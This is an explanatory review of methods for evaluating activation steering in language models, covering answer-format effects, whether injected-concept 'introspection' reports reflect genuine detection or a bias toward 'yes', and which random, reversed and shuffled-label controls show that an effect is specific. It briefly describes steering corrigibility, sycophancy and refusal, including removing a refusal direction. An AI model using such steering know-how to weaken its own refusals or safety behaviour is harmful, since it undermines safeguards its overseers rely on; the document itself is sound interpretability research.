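Reassigning the letters may not reveal that a vector is amplifying the model's existing preference. A competent model usually prefers the same answer whichever letter it has, so the vector would appear to act on the answer's meaning. The test also needs questions that the unsteered model gets wrong.

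### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

Removing the answer options is a more demanding test. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) asked a model steered towards corrigibility whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. Given options A and B, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change", but with no options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

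However, steering can have an effect that the replies don't show. In another example, Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model still chose to wait, but steering had made "latter" and "immediate" equally probable as the next word.

They therefore measured the likelihood of whole written answers that did or did not show the behaviour, and reported the change for each kind separately. The short-term-thinking vector made both the unwanted and the wanted answers less likely. The margin between them would have improved even though steering had not made the wanted answers more likely.

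Gao and colleagues compared the two formats using Panickssery and colleagues' vectors in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B. Three language models scored the open-ended replies from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The open-ended tests used twice the steering strength.

| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin, 13B and 7B | Change in open-ended score, 13B and 7B |
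|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.81, +2.82 | +2.72, +0.29 |
| Refusal | +3.76, +2.80 | +0.10, −0.36 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing at the expense of truth) | −0.66, −0.29 | +0.49, +1.74 |

The refusal vector moved the models towards the option that described refusing, even when A and B were swapped, but it did not make them refuse more in their own words. A vector can therefore make a model favour a description of a behaviour without making it produce that behaviour. Conversely, a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the sycophancy vector's effect on open-ended replies.

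Steering can work without any answer options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they wrote summaries, and could control topic, sentiment and reading difficulty. In the smallest Llama model, a steering strength of 2 raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. These effects can't come from a preference for an answer letter, but they could partly come from a preference for certain words, such as positive adjectives. At high strengths, the models invented facts that fitted the desired sentiment, then began repeating words associated with it.

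## Do models detect injected concepts, or does injection make them say yes?

When a model reports an injected thought, it may have detected the change to its activations, or the injection may only have made it more likely to say "yes". In one small model, this bias toward "yes" explains the whole effect. In several larger models it probably doesn't, although the control that first seemed to rule out this explanation was too weak to do so.

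### The original experiments

Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models. He told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injected vector was the model's activation when asked to talk about a particular word, minus its average activation for other words. The injection continued while the model answered.

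Another language model graded the answers. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, name the right concept and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect anything.

A lack of false alarms on trials without an injection doesn't show whether the injection itself biases the model toward "yes". A vector that only made the model say "yes" would also produce hits on the injected trials and no false alarms on the others. With 100 trials of each kind, 20 hits and no false alarms give a corrected d' of 1.75, whether the model detects the concept or is only biased toward "yes". The injection is both the signal to be detected and the possible source of bias, so the useful comparison is with other questions asked under the same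 injection.

Lindsey made that comparison in Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers "No". Injecting the concept vectors did not increase the share of "Yes" answers. With random vectors, the model reported nothing until the vectors were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

The model might also have claimed a detection just to have a reason to talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials.

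### Why a flat control can hide an offset

Suppose injection has no specific effect and simply adds 3 to the margin of "Yes" over "No" on every question.

| Question | Margin before | Margin after | P(Yes) before | P(Yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | −5 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

The model would now usually claim to detect a thought, but it would say that the Earth is flat less than 1% of the time. The control barely changes only because its answer is so obvious. Sridharan (2026) makes this objection to Lindsey's control in *Introspection or entropy?*.

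Another of Lindsey's prompts, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", started closer to the threshold between "No" and "Yes". Opus 4.1 answered it affirmatively in 20% of trials without injection and 42% with it, but only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested awareness of the concept. The increase is about 1.1 in log-odds, which would raise the probability of "Yes" to only 0.001 on a control question with a margin of −8. The control therefore can't rule out that a general shift toward "Yes" produced many of these affirmative answers.

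### Equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured margins instead. They injected concept vectors into the tokens of a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought there. In the control, they made the same injections but asked a factual question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They used ten concepts and 40 combinations of layer and injection strength.

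Without injection, the margin on the detection question was −3.96. The strongest injection at layer 0 raised it by 3.19, increasing the probability of "Yes" from 0.02 to 0.32. By the researchers' measure, which adjusts for the model's initial preference for "No", detection accuracy was 97.3%. But the same injection raised the control margin by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

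| Injection layer | Shift on detection question | Shift on control questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

These figures are averages over the five strengths. The shift stays at about −0.4 from layer 16 onwards, which is odd because a vector added to earlier tokens at layer 30 has almost no layers left in which to influence the answer. This part of the shift probably comes from how the baseline was measured, not from the injection. It can't explain the agreement at layer 0, where both shifts are large and positive.

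### Does the equality recur in other models?

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026) reports the same correlation of 0.999. Three of the same researchers obtained it for the same model and the same 40 combinations, so it is not an independent replication.

*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) found a similar pattern in another model, Mistral 22B. The margins on both the detection question and the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" rose with steering strength. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "Yes" to the detection question and "No" to the arithmetic question. Counting only these answers would suggest that the model had detected the injection without a general bias toward "Yes", even though the two margins followed much the same curve.

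A reader who repeated Godet's test on Gemma 2 models got mixed results. For some concepts, the detection and control curves seemed to reflect a shared bias. For "logic" in the 27B model, however, injection changed the detection answer to "Yes" while the control margin stayed below its starting value, which an offset common to both questions could not cause.

Sridharan ran the largest comparison, with 50 concepts in 14 open models from five families. The score was the shift on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions. It averaged 0.013, which looks like Hahami and colleagues' result, but individual models ranged from +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The post's 95% interval for the average, −0.14 to 0.16, is too narrow to describe models in general. If each model counts as one observation, the four most extreme scores alone imply an interval of at least ±1. The near-zero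 average is therefore weak evidence about any particular model.

### Compression towards zero

Much of the variation in Sridharan's results depended on each question's starting margin. Injection tended to move margins towards zero, so they rose most on questions that started with a confident "No". This is a rescaling by a factor below 1, which changes the difference between two questions' shifts whenever their starting margins differ.

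In Qwen-32B, for example, the detection margin started at −2.4 and rose by 0.72, about 30% of the way to zero. The factual margins started at −8.9 on average and rose by 3.55, about 40% of the way. If both had moved exactly 40% of the way, the score would have been −2.6, close to the −2.83 Sridharan measured. The negative score therefore mostly reflects the starting margins. Compression could just as easily produce a positive score if the detection question started with the more confident "No".

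A reversed question can distinguish compression from a preference for "Yes". Sridharan asked "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and paired it with factual questions whose answer is "Yes", such as whether the Earth is round. A preference for "Yes" should raise the factual margins further, while compression should lower them.

They fell in several models, including Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, but other models behaved differently. In Mistral-123B, injection moved the detection question towards "No", the correct answer, and the factual questions towards "Yes". Neither a preference for "Yes" nor compression alone would produce both shifts. In Qwen-14B, injection moved the detection question towards "Yes", making the model more inclined to say that there had been no injection. Across all the questions, the starting margin still predicted most of the shift.

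### Controls with room to move

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used control questions with a wider range of starting probabilities. It extends an experiment that Vogel (2025) ran on the same 32B Qwen model in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. The researchers injected the vector only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed text, then removed it and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the activations that the model had stored from the opening exchange.

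With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The table compares this rise with the largest changes on the control questions under the same description of the experiment.

| Type of question | Example | P(yes) before injection | Largest change, in points |
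|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious "no" | Are you a human? | About 0% | Under 0.2 |
| Obvious "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Under 0.2 |
| No clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 |
| Common misconception | Do snakes have eyelids? | Varies | 25.8 |
| Detection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.8% | 39.1 |

The first two rows are weak evidence against an offset. The detection question rises by about 4.4 in log-odds. The same rise would move an obvious "no" question by less than 0.2 percentage points if its margin started below about −10.6. Margins that low are realistic, since the factual questions in two of Sridharan's Qwen models started at about −18 and −25.

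The questions without a clear answer are a better test, because a rise of 4.4 from a margin of zero would take the probability from 50% to 99%. The largest observed change was 8 points. This is strong evidence against a pure offset if the individual questions started near 50%. If the average combined confident "yes" answers with confident "no" answers, an offset would have moved it much less.

Compression would leave questions near 50% almost unchanged, but it would visibly affect the obvious "no" questions. Moving the detection margin from −4.8 to −0.4 means shrinking it by more than 90%. The same compression would move a control margin of −20 to −1.7, which is a 15% probability of "yes", but the answers to the obvious questions barely changed. The two groups of controls therefore exclude different kinds of generic shift.

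The misconception questions are harder to dismiss because, in several conditions, injection shifted the answers to them more than it shifted answers to the detection question. Injection may therefore have a larger effect on any question the model is unsure about. But there were only four misconception questions, and one asked whether the model could remember previous conversations, which is also a question about the model itself.

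The prompt's wording also affected the results in ways that no simple account predicts. When the prompt included a poetic document about attention, the model answered "yes" 47% of the time without injection and less often with it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection raised the false-positive rate to 97% and reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Controls that resemble the detection question

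Factual questions have different starting margins from the detection question. They also don't mention experiments, injected thoughts or unusual experiences, so they can't reveal a tendency to agree with claims about such things. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) therefore uses controls that imitate the detection prompt.

They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, and Llama did so in 31.7%. Neither model produced a false positive in trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

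*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* (2026) reports no successes in 400 trials on the second of these models. This contradicts Lederman and Mahowald's result less than it seems to, because the trials covered layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald's best layer was 30. At layer 80, they too found correct identifications in only 0.7% of replies. The failed replication also used only two concepts and a version of the model with reduced numerical precision, as *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett & Wilson's control group* (2026) notes.

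Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general preference for "yes" on 20 ordinary factual questions. Under injection, Qwen changed its answer in under 3% of trials on all but one of the questions it had originally answered "no". The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where it changed its answer in 22.7% of trials. But on two questions it had originally answered "yes", including whether household fires can destroy diamonds, it answered "yes" in close to 50% of trials under injection. Answers to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' misconception questions were also sensitive to injection in uncertain cases.

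The imitation prompts produced more agreement. One told Qwen that the researcher might have given it the sensation of having hands. With injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, the model said in 29% of coherent replies that it had hands and could feel them. Another prompt asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and under the same injection the model said "yes" 16.3% of the time.

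Both rates are lower than the rate for the real detection question at that layer, and Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence of detection beyond a prompt-specific bias. This argument has the same weakness as the flat-control argument. Without injection, the model never said "yes" to the cow question and never reported an injected thought, but the two questions could still have had different margins between "yes" and "no". If injection adds 5 to both margins, a question that starts at −5 rises to 0 and gets 50% "yes" answers, while one that starts at −6.6 rises to −1.6 and gets 17%.

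As a further control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but with injection at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. At the remaining layers it reported more detections for itself, and in an earlier version of the paper they treated that gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it reported few detections for itself too, and they withdrew the interpretation.

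### What forced choice rules out and what it leaves open

Hahami and colleagues also used a forced choice to avoid the preference for "yes". They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one contained the injected thought. They repeated the test with the injection in each position, which averages out a preference for a particular number. Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had shown no detection, chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

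In a second test, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer. Localisation fell to chance beyond layer 8, and accuracy at comparing strengths averaged 47% from layer 15 onwards.

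The 88% and 83% figures come from the best combinations of layer and strength. Across all the combinations in *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, an 8B Llama model located the sentence an average of 16.8% of the time and identified the stronger injection 44.1% of the time, which is below chance. Training on the localisation task raised a 1B model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its average on the untrained comparison task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, so there is little evidence that it learned a general ability to compare injections.

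These tests show that the model's answers contain information about the injection, but not that the model can tell *whether* an injection took place. The localisation prompt supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to fill in the sentence number.

They also don't show what the model based its choice on. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) developed a version with five sentences, so chance accuracy is 20%. A reader tried this version on Qwen 2.5 14B with different questions about the same sentences.

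| Question | How often the model chose the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| Which sentence has the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which is most concrete? | 1.0% |

The vectors pointed from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal", so they probably made the sentence seem more abstract. The model could then have answered the first question by choosing the most abstract sentence. One reply to this experiment was that an injected thought should seem abstract or out of place. That may be right, but a model could find a sentence strange without monitoring its own activations.

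Early injection makes this concern more serious. At layers 0 to 3, adding a vector to a sentence's tokens acts much like changing the words, so the model may be able to find the altered sentence through ordinary reading. Hahami and colleagues attribute the ability to general-purpose attention. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head at layer 3 increased its attention most on the injected sentence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also did not test whether their model could tell a changed activation from a strange input.

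### Naming the concept

Lindsey counted a success only if the model named the right concept, which a preference for "yes" would not by itself make it do. But a vector for "oceans" makes the word "oceans" more likely for as long as it is active, an effect Sridharan calls concept leakage. Injection first pushes the model toward "yes", and the vector then pushes it toward the right name.

Lederman and Mahowald's results support the view that detecting an injection and identifying the concept are separate steps. When Qwen claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the injection was at layer 35, correct names appeared at about the 43rd word and wrong names at about the 12th.

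In another test, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. The detection rate hardly changed, but from layer 50 onwards the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Leakage therefore explains many of the correct names. The detection rate is less informative, because the vector was still active while the model read the question and could have biased its answer then.

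Sridharan tested the link between detection and content more directly by asking models whether they detected a thought about oceans while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". The two injections raised the "Yes" margin by similar amounts, and none of the 14 models showed a significant difference between them. This rules out a reliable report about the concept. A model that noticed only that something was wrong could give the same results, so the test doesn't distinguish content-free detection from a generic shift toward "Yes".

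The best evidence that the content of an injection survives comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. After removing the vector, they gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a number, leakage of a concept word such as "truth" would not favour the right digit. They read the model's answer near the last layer and found that it carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept under the best of 24 prompts, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification.

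Success varied by concept. With one prompt, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of trials where it was injected, but also in 43% of all trials. It almost never chose "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as coming from an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

### The best case for a generic shift

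The most plausible generic explanation is that injection makes the model less confident in its default "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence for this, although it argues that models do detect injected concepts. It compares Gemma3-27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without injection and about 40% with it. The later version made no false claims and detected roughly 39% of injections at the researchers' preferred strength.

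They conclude that the ability emerges from this later training. But a push towards uncertainty would produce the same pattern. It would have little effect on a model that already says "yes" 42% of the time, and a large effect on one that has learned to confidently say "no".

The mechanism they describe also resembles a loss of confidence. They found "gate" features, learned components of the network's activity, that promote "No" and become less active under injection. Restoring 200 of these features to their normal activity during injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Many of the gates are associated with text in or just before negative answers to all kinds of questions. If the gates promote "No" in general, suppressing them could make the model less sure of any negative answer.

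Some of the gains in detection could also come from a lower threshold for saying yes. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They interpret this as a hidden ability that refusal training had suppressed. The new rates give a d' of 1.81. The original d' would have been the same if the true false-positive rate had been about one in 800, which is low enough that a test could easily produce no false positives.

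### The best case for detection

Pure compression can't raise the probability of "yes" from near zero to more than 50%, and some detection rates are well above that. Macar and colleagues report 97% for the concept "trees". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B with the document about introspection. Even if the model never said "yes" when nothing was injected, it must have said "yes" to at least 77% of injections to reach that accuracy.

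An added preference for "yes" could explain the rest. Macar and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which some concept vectors point in a "yes" direction. If that were the whole explanation, reversing a vector should reverse its effect. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of these pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought. Removing the activity of the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" also did not meaningfully change detection.

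The two-direction result rules out a linear push but not disruption, because a disturbance can have the same effect in either direction. Lederman and Mahowald's internal measurements give better evidence about disruption. At each layer, they estimated the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". This ratio is another form of the margin and does not saturate. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio in the middle layers was still often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value, a rise of 2.3 to 6.9 in the margin. On factual questions answered "no", injection lowered the ratio at most layers.

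Neither a shared offset nor compression would raise one margin and lower the other when both start below zero. The detection signal in these two large models therefore seems to depend on the question, unlike the shift in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the signal was measured in intermediate layers, and the final layers suppress much of it before the model answers.

A more direct test would measure the gates in Gemma under injection, both on the detection question and on factual questions with the same starting margin. If injection suppresses the gates equally on both, the reports probably come from a general loss of confidence. If it suppresses them only when the question is about an injected thought, a generic shift would no longer explain the result.

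## Which controls show that an effect is specific?

No single control shows that an effect is specific. Each control rules out a particular alternative explanation, and the most common control, a random vector of the same length, can't rule out an answer offset.

In a typical case, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a direction associated with declining to answer changed how often the models declined, while random directions of the same length produced no clear trend. The paper concludes that the direction's orientation caused the effect, rather than the size of the disturbance. This conclusion is reasonable, although the control was run only once. However, a direction that only promoted the words "I don't know" would also have passed this test.

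| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random direction | Any vector of this length would do the same | Answer offset, letter preference |
| Orthogonal direction | Any vector of this length at right angles to the steering vector would do the same | Answer offset, letter preference |
| Random direction matched on off-target KL | Any vector that disturbs unrelated outputs this much would do the same | Answer offset, letter preference |
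| Reversed vector | Damage that moves answers the same way whichever way the vector points | Answer offset, which also reverses |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure yields an equally effective vector whatever the labels | Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, such as "Yes" against "No" |
| Pure yes/no vector | Only a preference for "Yes" too weak to explain the effect | Whether the steering vector works through such a preference |
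| Vector for a rival concept | Whatever the two vectors share | Differences in their general strength |
| Control questions | A shift common to all questions | A shift confined to the target type of question |
| Counterbalanced answers | A preference for a letter, word or position | A preference for one meaning on every item |

### Why a "yes" vector beats random directions

Suppose a model's final activation has 5,120 numbers, and we add a steering vector that points exactly from "No" to "Yes". It adds 4 to the margin on every X-ray, whether the patient is sick or healthy. A random vector of the same length adds 4 times the cosine of its angle to that direction. In 5,120 dimensions, these cosines average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√5120, or about 0.014, so a random vector typically moves the margin by about 0.06 in either direction.

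The "yes" vector's effect is about 70 standard deviations from the random average, although the vector contains nothing about pneumonia. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the "yes" direction would add 0.4 to the margin, or seven standard deviations, though that component is only 1% of its squared length. The comparison with random vectors fails because it uses margins. Neither the "yes" vector nor the random ones change the AUC here, so comparing changes in AUC would have shown no difference between them.

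Gao and colleagues' vectors are a real example, since most of their advantage over random vectors followed the letters when the answer key changed.

Orthogonal directions have the same weakness. Random directions in a large space are already almost orthogonal to the steering vector, so making the angle exact changes little. An exactly orthogonal control can also still have an effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and calculated which direction would raise their score fastest. The steering vector's cosine with that direction was only 0.15, so about 98% of the direction's squared length was orthogonal to the steering vector.

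*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) used both controls when steering GPT-2 small towards reassuring answers. The reassuring answer's margin rose with steering strength, but stayed flat with the random and orthogonal vectors. However, the reassuring answer was always option A, and *CBMAS* built its steering vector by subtracting activations after "I choose (B)" from activations after "I choose (A)". A vector that only promoted the letter A could have produced the same results.

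### Matching how much the vectors disturb the model

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently, because later layers amplify some directions and almost ignore others. Researchers can correct for this by matching the vectors on off-target KL, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs on unrelated prompts. For small interventions,

off-target KL ≈ ½ × strength² × S

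where S measures how strongly the output distribution reacts to a step along the vector. If the steering vector gives a divergence of 0.10 and an equally long random vector gives 0.025, doubling the random vector's strength roughly matches them.

Luo and colleagues derive what this does to the comparison. If the slope is the rate at which the behaviour score rises along the vector, then

change in score ≈ √(2 × off-target KL) × slope / √S

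Vectors matched on divergence still differ in how much they change the score. A "yes" vector can pass this control too, because it raises a score that counts "Yes" answers by a large amount relative to its divergence.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied the method to contrastive activation addition in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, across seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose a layer, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without reducing accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and Raj used the lower end of a confidence interval to judge whether a strength met it.

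This gave 109 distinct settings, which Raj calls operating points. Some increased a behaviour and others reduced it. On average, the probability of the behaviour moved in the intended direction by 0.124 on new test questions and by 0.125 on the questions used for selection, so choosing the best settings had not inflated the result.

Raj then tested 20 control vectors of each kind at every operating point. The unrelated prompts for the KL control were 48 questions, eight from each of the other six behaviours. Raj adjusted each random vector's strength to bring its next-token divergence within 10% of the steering vector's. This worked for 94.7% of the random vectors overall, but only 82% in Mistral.

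| Vector | Mean gain in the intended direction | Operating points where the steering vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.124 | |
| Norm-matched random | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, matched on off-target KL | 0.003 | 84.4% |

The averages near zero are weak evidence that random vectors have little effect. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so any effect that reverses with the vector's sign cancels over many draws, however large it is in each draw. An effect that doesn't reverse can also cancel, because the table combines attempts to increase each behaviour with attempts to reduce it. If every disturbance raised the probability of a behaviour by 0.05, the change would count as +0.05 when the aim was to increase the behaviour and −0.05 when the aim was to reduce it.

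The last column is better evidence because it compares the steering vector with the spread of the controls. By that measure, the learned direction usually matters. The comparison still somewhat favours the steering vector, because Raj chose the layer and strength to suit it and tested the controls at the same layer. Raj also scored answers by their meaning, which protects against a letter preference if the letters are balanced. It doesn't protect against a preference for "Yes" when "Yes" is usually the answer that shows the behaviour.

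### Random directions have effects of their own

When an experiment steers in only one direction, a shift that random vectors also produce doesn't cancel out. Luo and colleagues matched 320 random directions to their anti-sycophancy vector on off-target KL. The random directions raised the margin of the wanted answer by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the 4.23 increase from the steering vector. Effects that depend on a random vector's sign should nearly cancel over 320 draws, so most of the average increase is probably a generic response to perturbing the model.

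In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed a generic shift in written stories. They trained a classifier to predict from OLMo-3.1-32B's activations whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it changes a relationship or a character's place in a group. They then steered the model along the classifier's direction and generated 100 stories per condition. At strength 16, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.13 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.36 points.

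A random direction at right angles to the classifier's also lowered the share, by 6.58 points at strength 16 and 7.81 at strength 32. The baseline therefore affects whether steering seems to raise the share more or lower it more. Measured against the random direction instead of the unsteered model, the effects at strength 16 are +23.70 and −17.78 points. The study tested only one random direction, so it can't show whether most directions reduce social events or this one happened to.

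In one test in *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), steering a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. In the opposite direction, however, random vectors shifted some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

These models may default to English when an intervention disrupts them. Srivastav found that, in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English, steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. Removing the language direction at the last layer of the small Qwen model also cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. A successful switch to English is therefore weaker evidence of a specific effect than a successful switch to Chinese. The same caution applies whenever a damaged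 model would produce the target behaviour anyway.

Random vectors can also produce effects that look meaningful. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas that models adopt, between 40% and 72% of the random directions at each layer had effects consistent enough to pass the paper's first filter. Most of these effects held for only a few types of prompt, unlike those of the learned features. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions modestly improved accuracy on three tasks, including a general knowledge test.

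### How many random directions are enough?

With n random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the steering vector beats all of them. Some random directions could still be at least as effective as the steering vector, and the last column gives the largest share of such directions that n draws would have at least a 5% chance of missing entirely.

| Random vectors | Smallest p-value | Share that could be as effective |
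|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 3% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.9% |

Results from small samples can also vary widely. *GEMS* (2026) tested whether its vectors promoted words associated with a moral viewpoint, using random vectors from three seeds as controls. The random vectors raised the probability of those words in 10% to 76% of cases, depending on the seed and condition. The intended vectors did so in about 77% of cases on average.

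Twenty random draws are just enough for one test at the 5% level, and only if the steering vector beats all of them. They are too few for three such tests, because a standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three. They also can't locate a 97.5th percentile precisely, because it falls between the two largest of the 20 values. A vector no different from the random ones would exceed that estimate between 5% and 10% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

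Raj therefore treats the comparison as descriptive. Beating that percentile at 96.3% of the operating points is still far more than chance would produce, so the study supports the general pattern much better than it supports a claim about any one point. The 109 points are also not independent, since they come from 28 combinations of model and behaviour.

Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws for each of three types of control. They wanted significance at the 1% level after correction, but the smallest possible corrected p-value with 100 draws was 3/101, or about 0.03. They found by simulation that they needed at least 299 draws per type, and they used 320. More draws don't help if the controls are the wrong kind, because a vector that pushes the model toward "yes" has a larger effect than random directions, however many are drawn.

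### Reversed vectors

Testing a reversed vector takes only one more run. Half the difference between the original and reversed vectors' effects is the part that changes sign with the vector, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. In Jung and colleagues' OLMo test at strength 16, these parts were 20.7 and −3.6 points, so most of the effect followed the vector's direction.

The same method failed in Gemma. At high strengths, steering in either direction lowered the share of social events, and many of the stories became incoherent. Raj also found that steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score of free-form answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0 to 4 scale scored by another language model. The same settings had moved multiple-choice answers as intended.

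An answer offset passes this test perfectly. Reversing a vector that adds 4 to every margin gives one that subtracts 4.

### Shuffled labels

The researcher makes a shuffled vector by randomly swapping the two labels in about half the training pairs, then averaging the differences as before. *What Would Falsify It?* uses this control to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. It also draws random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would produce the same effect.

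These controls can be a much stricter test than ordinary random directions. The table shows the 95th percentile of each control's effects in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the steering vector's effect was 4.23.

| Control | 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 |
| Random direction among the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 |

Shuffled vectors do well partly because they can resemble the original. If every training pair gave the same difference, randomly swapping the two members of each pair would leave some multiple of that difference, and restoring the original length would produce either the steering vector or its exact reverse. Differences vary between real pairs, but a quarter of Luo and colleagues' shuffled vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. Using more pairs doesn't reduce the resemblance, because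 averaging after random swaps shrinks the shared part of the differences and the rest at the same rate.

Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the steering vector, so it failed the test at the 1% level. All four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the steering vector, so the failure is weak evidence that an unrelated direction would have worked as well. This similarity may also help explain why Raj's steering vectors beat the shuffled controls least often. Researchers who use this control should report the cosines.

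Passing the shuffled-label control would not have shown that the vector's effect was specific. In Luo and colleagues' training pairs, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". Shuffling the labels breaks that pattern as well as the intended one, so a vector that encoded only "No" could have passed.

### Yes/no vectors and rival concepts

A pure yes/no vector shows how much a preference for one answer can raise a score. In Farina and colleagues' X-ray study, it raised MedGemma's uncalibrated F1 as much as the pneumonia vectors did. A preference for "Yes" could therefore explain the pneumonia vectors' gain, but the equal gains don't show that it does.

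A vector for a rival concept is often a better control. For the X-rays, a researcher could build a fracture vector from statements that affirm or deny a fracture. It would contain the same affirmative language as the pneumonia vector. If it raised "Yes" just as much on the pneumonia question, the pneumonia vector's disease content would probably not be responsible for its effect. Shih and colleagues ran this type of test in Qwen and found that a vector for a different task worked as well as the intended one.

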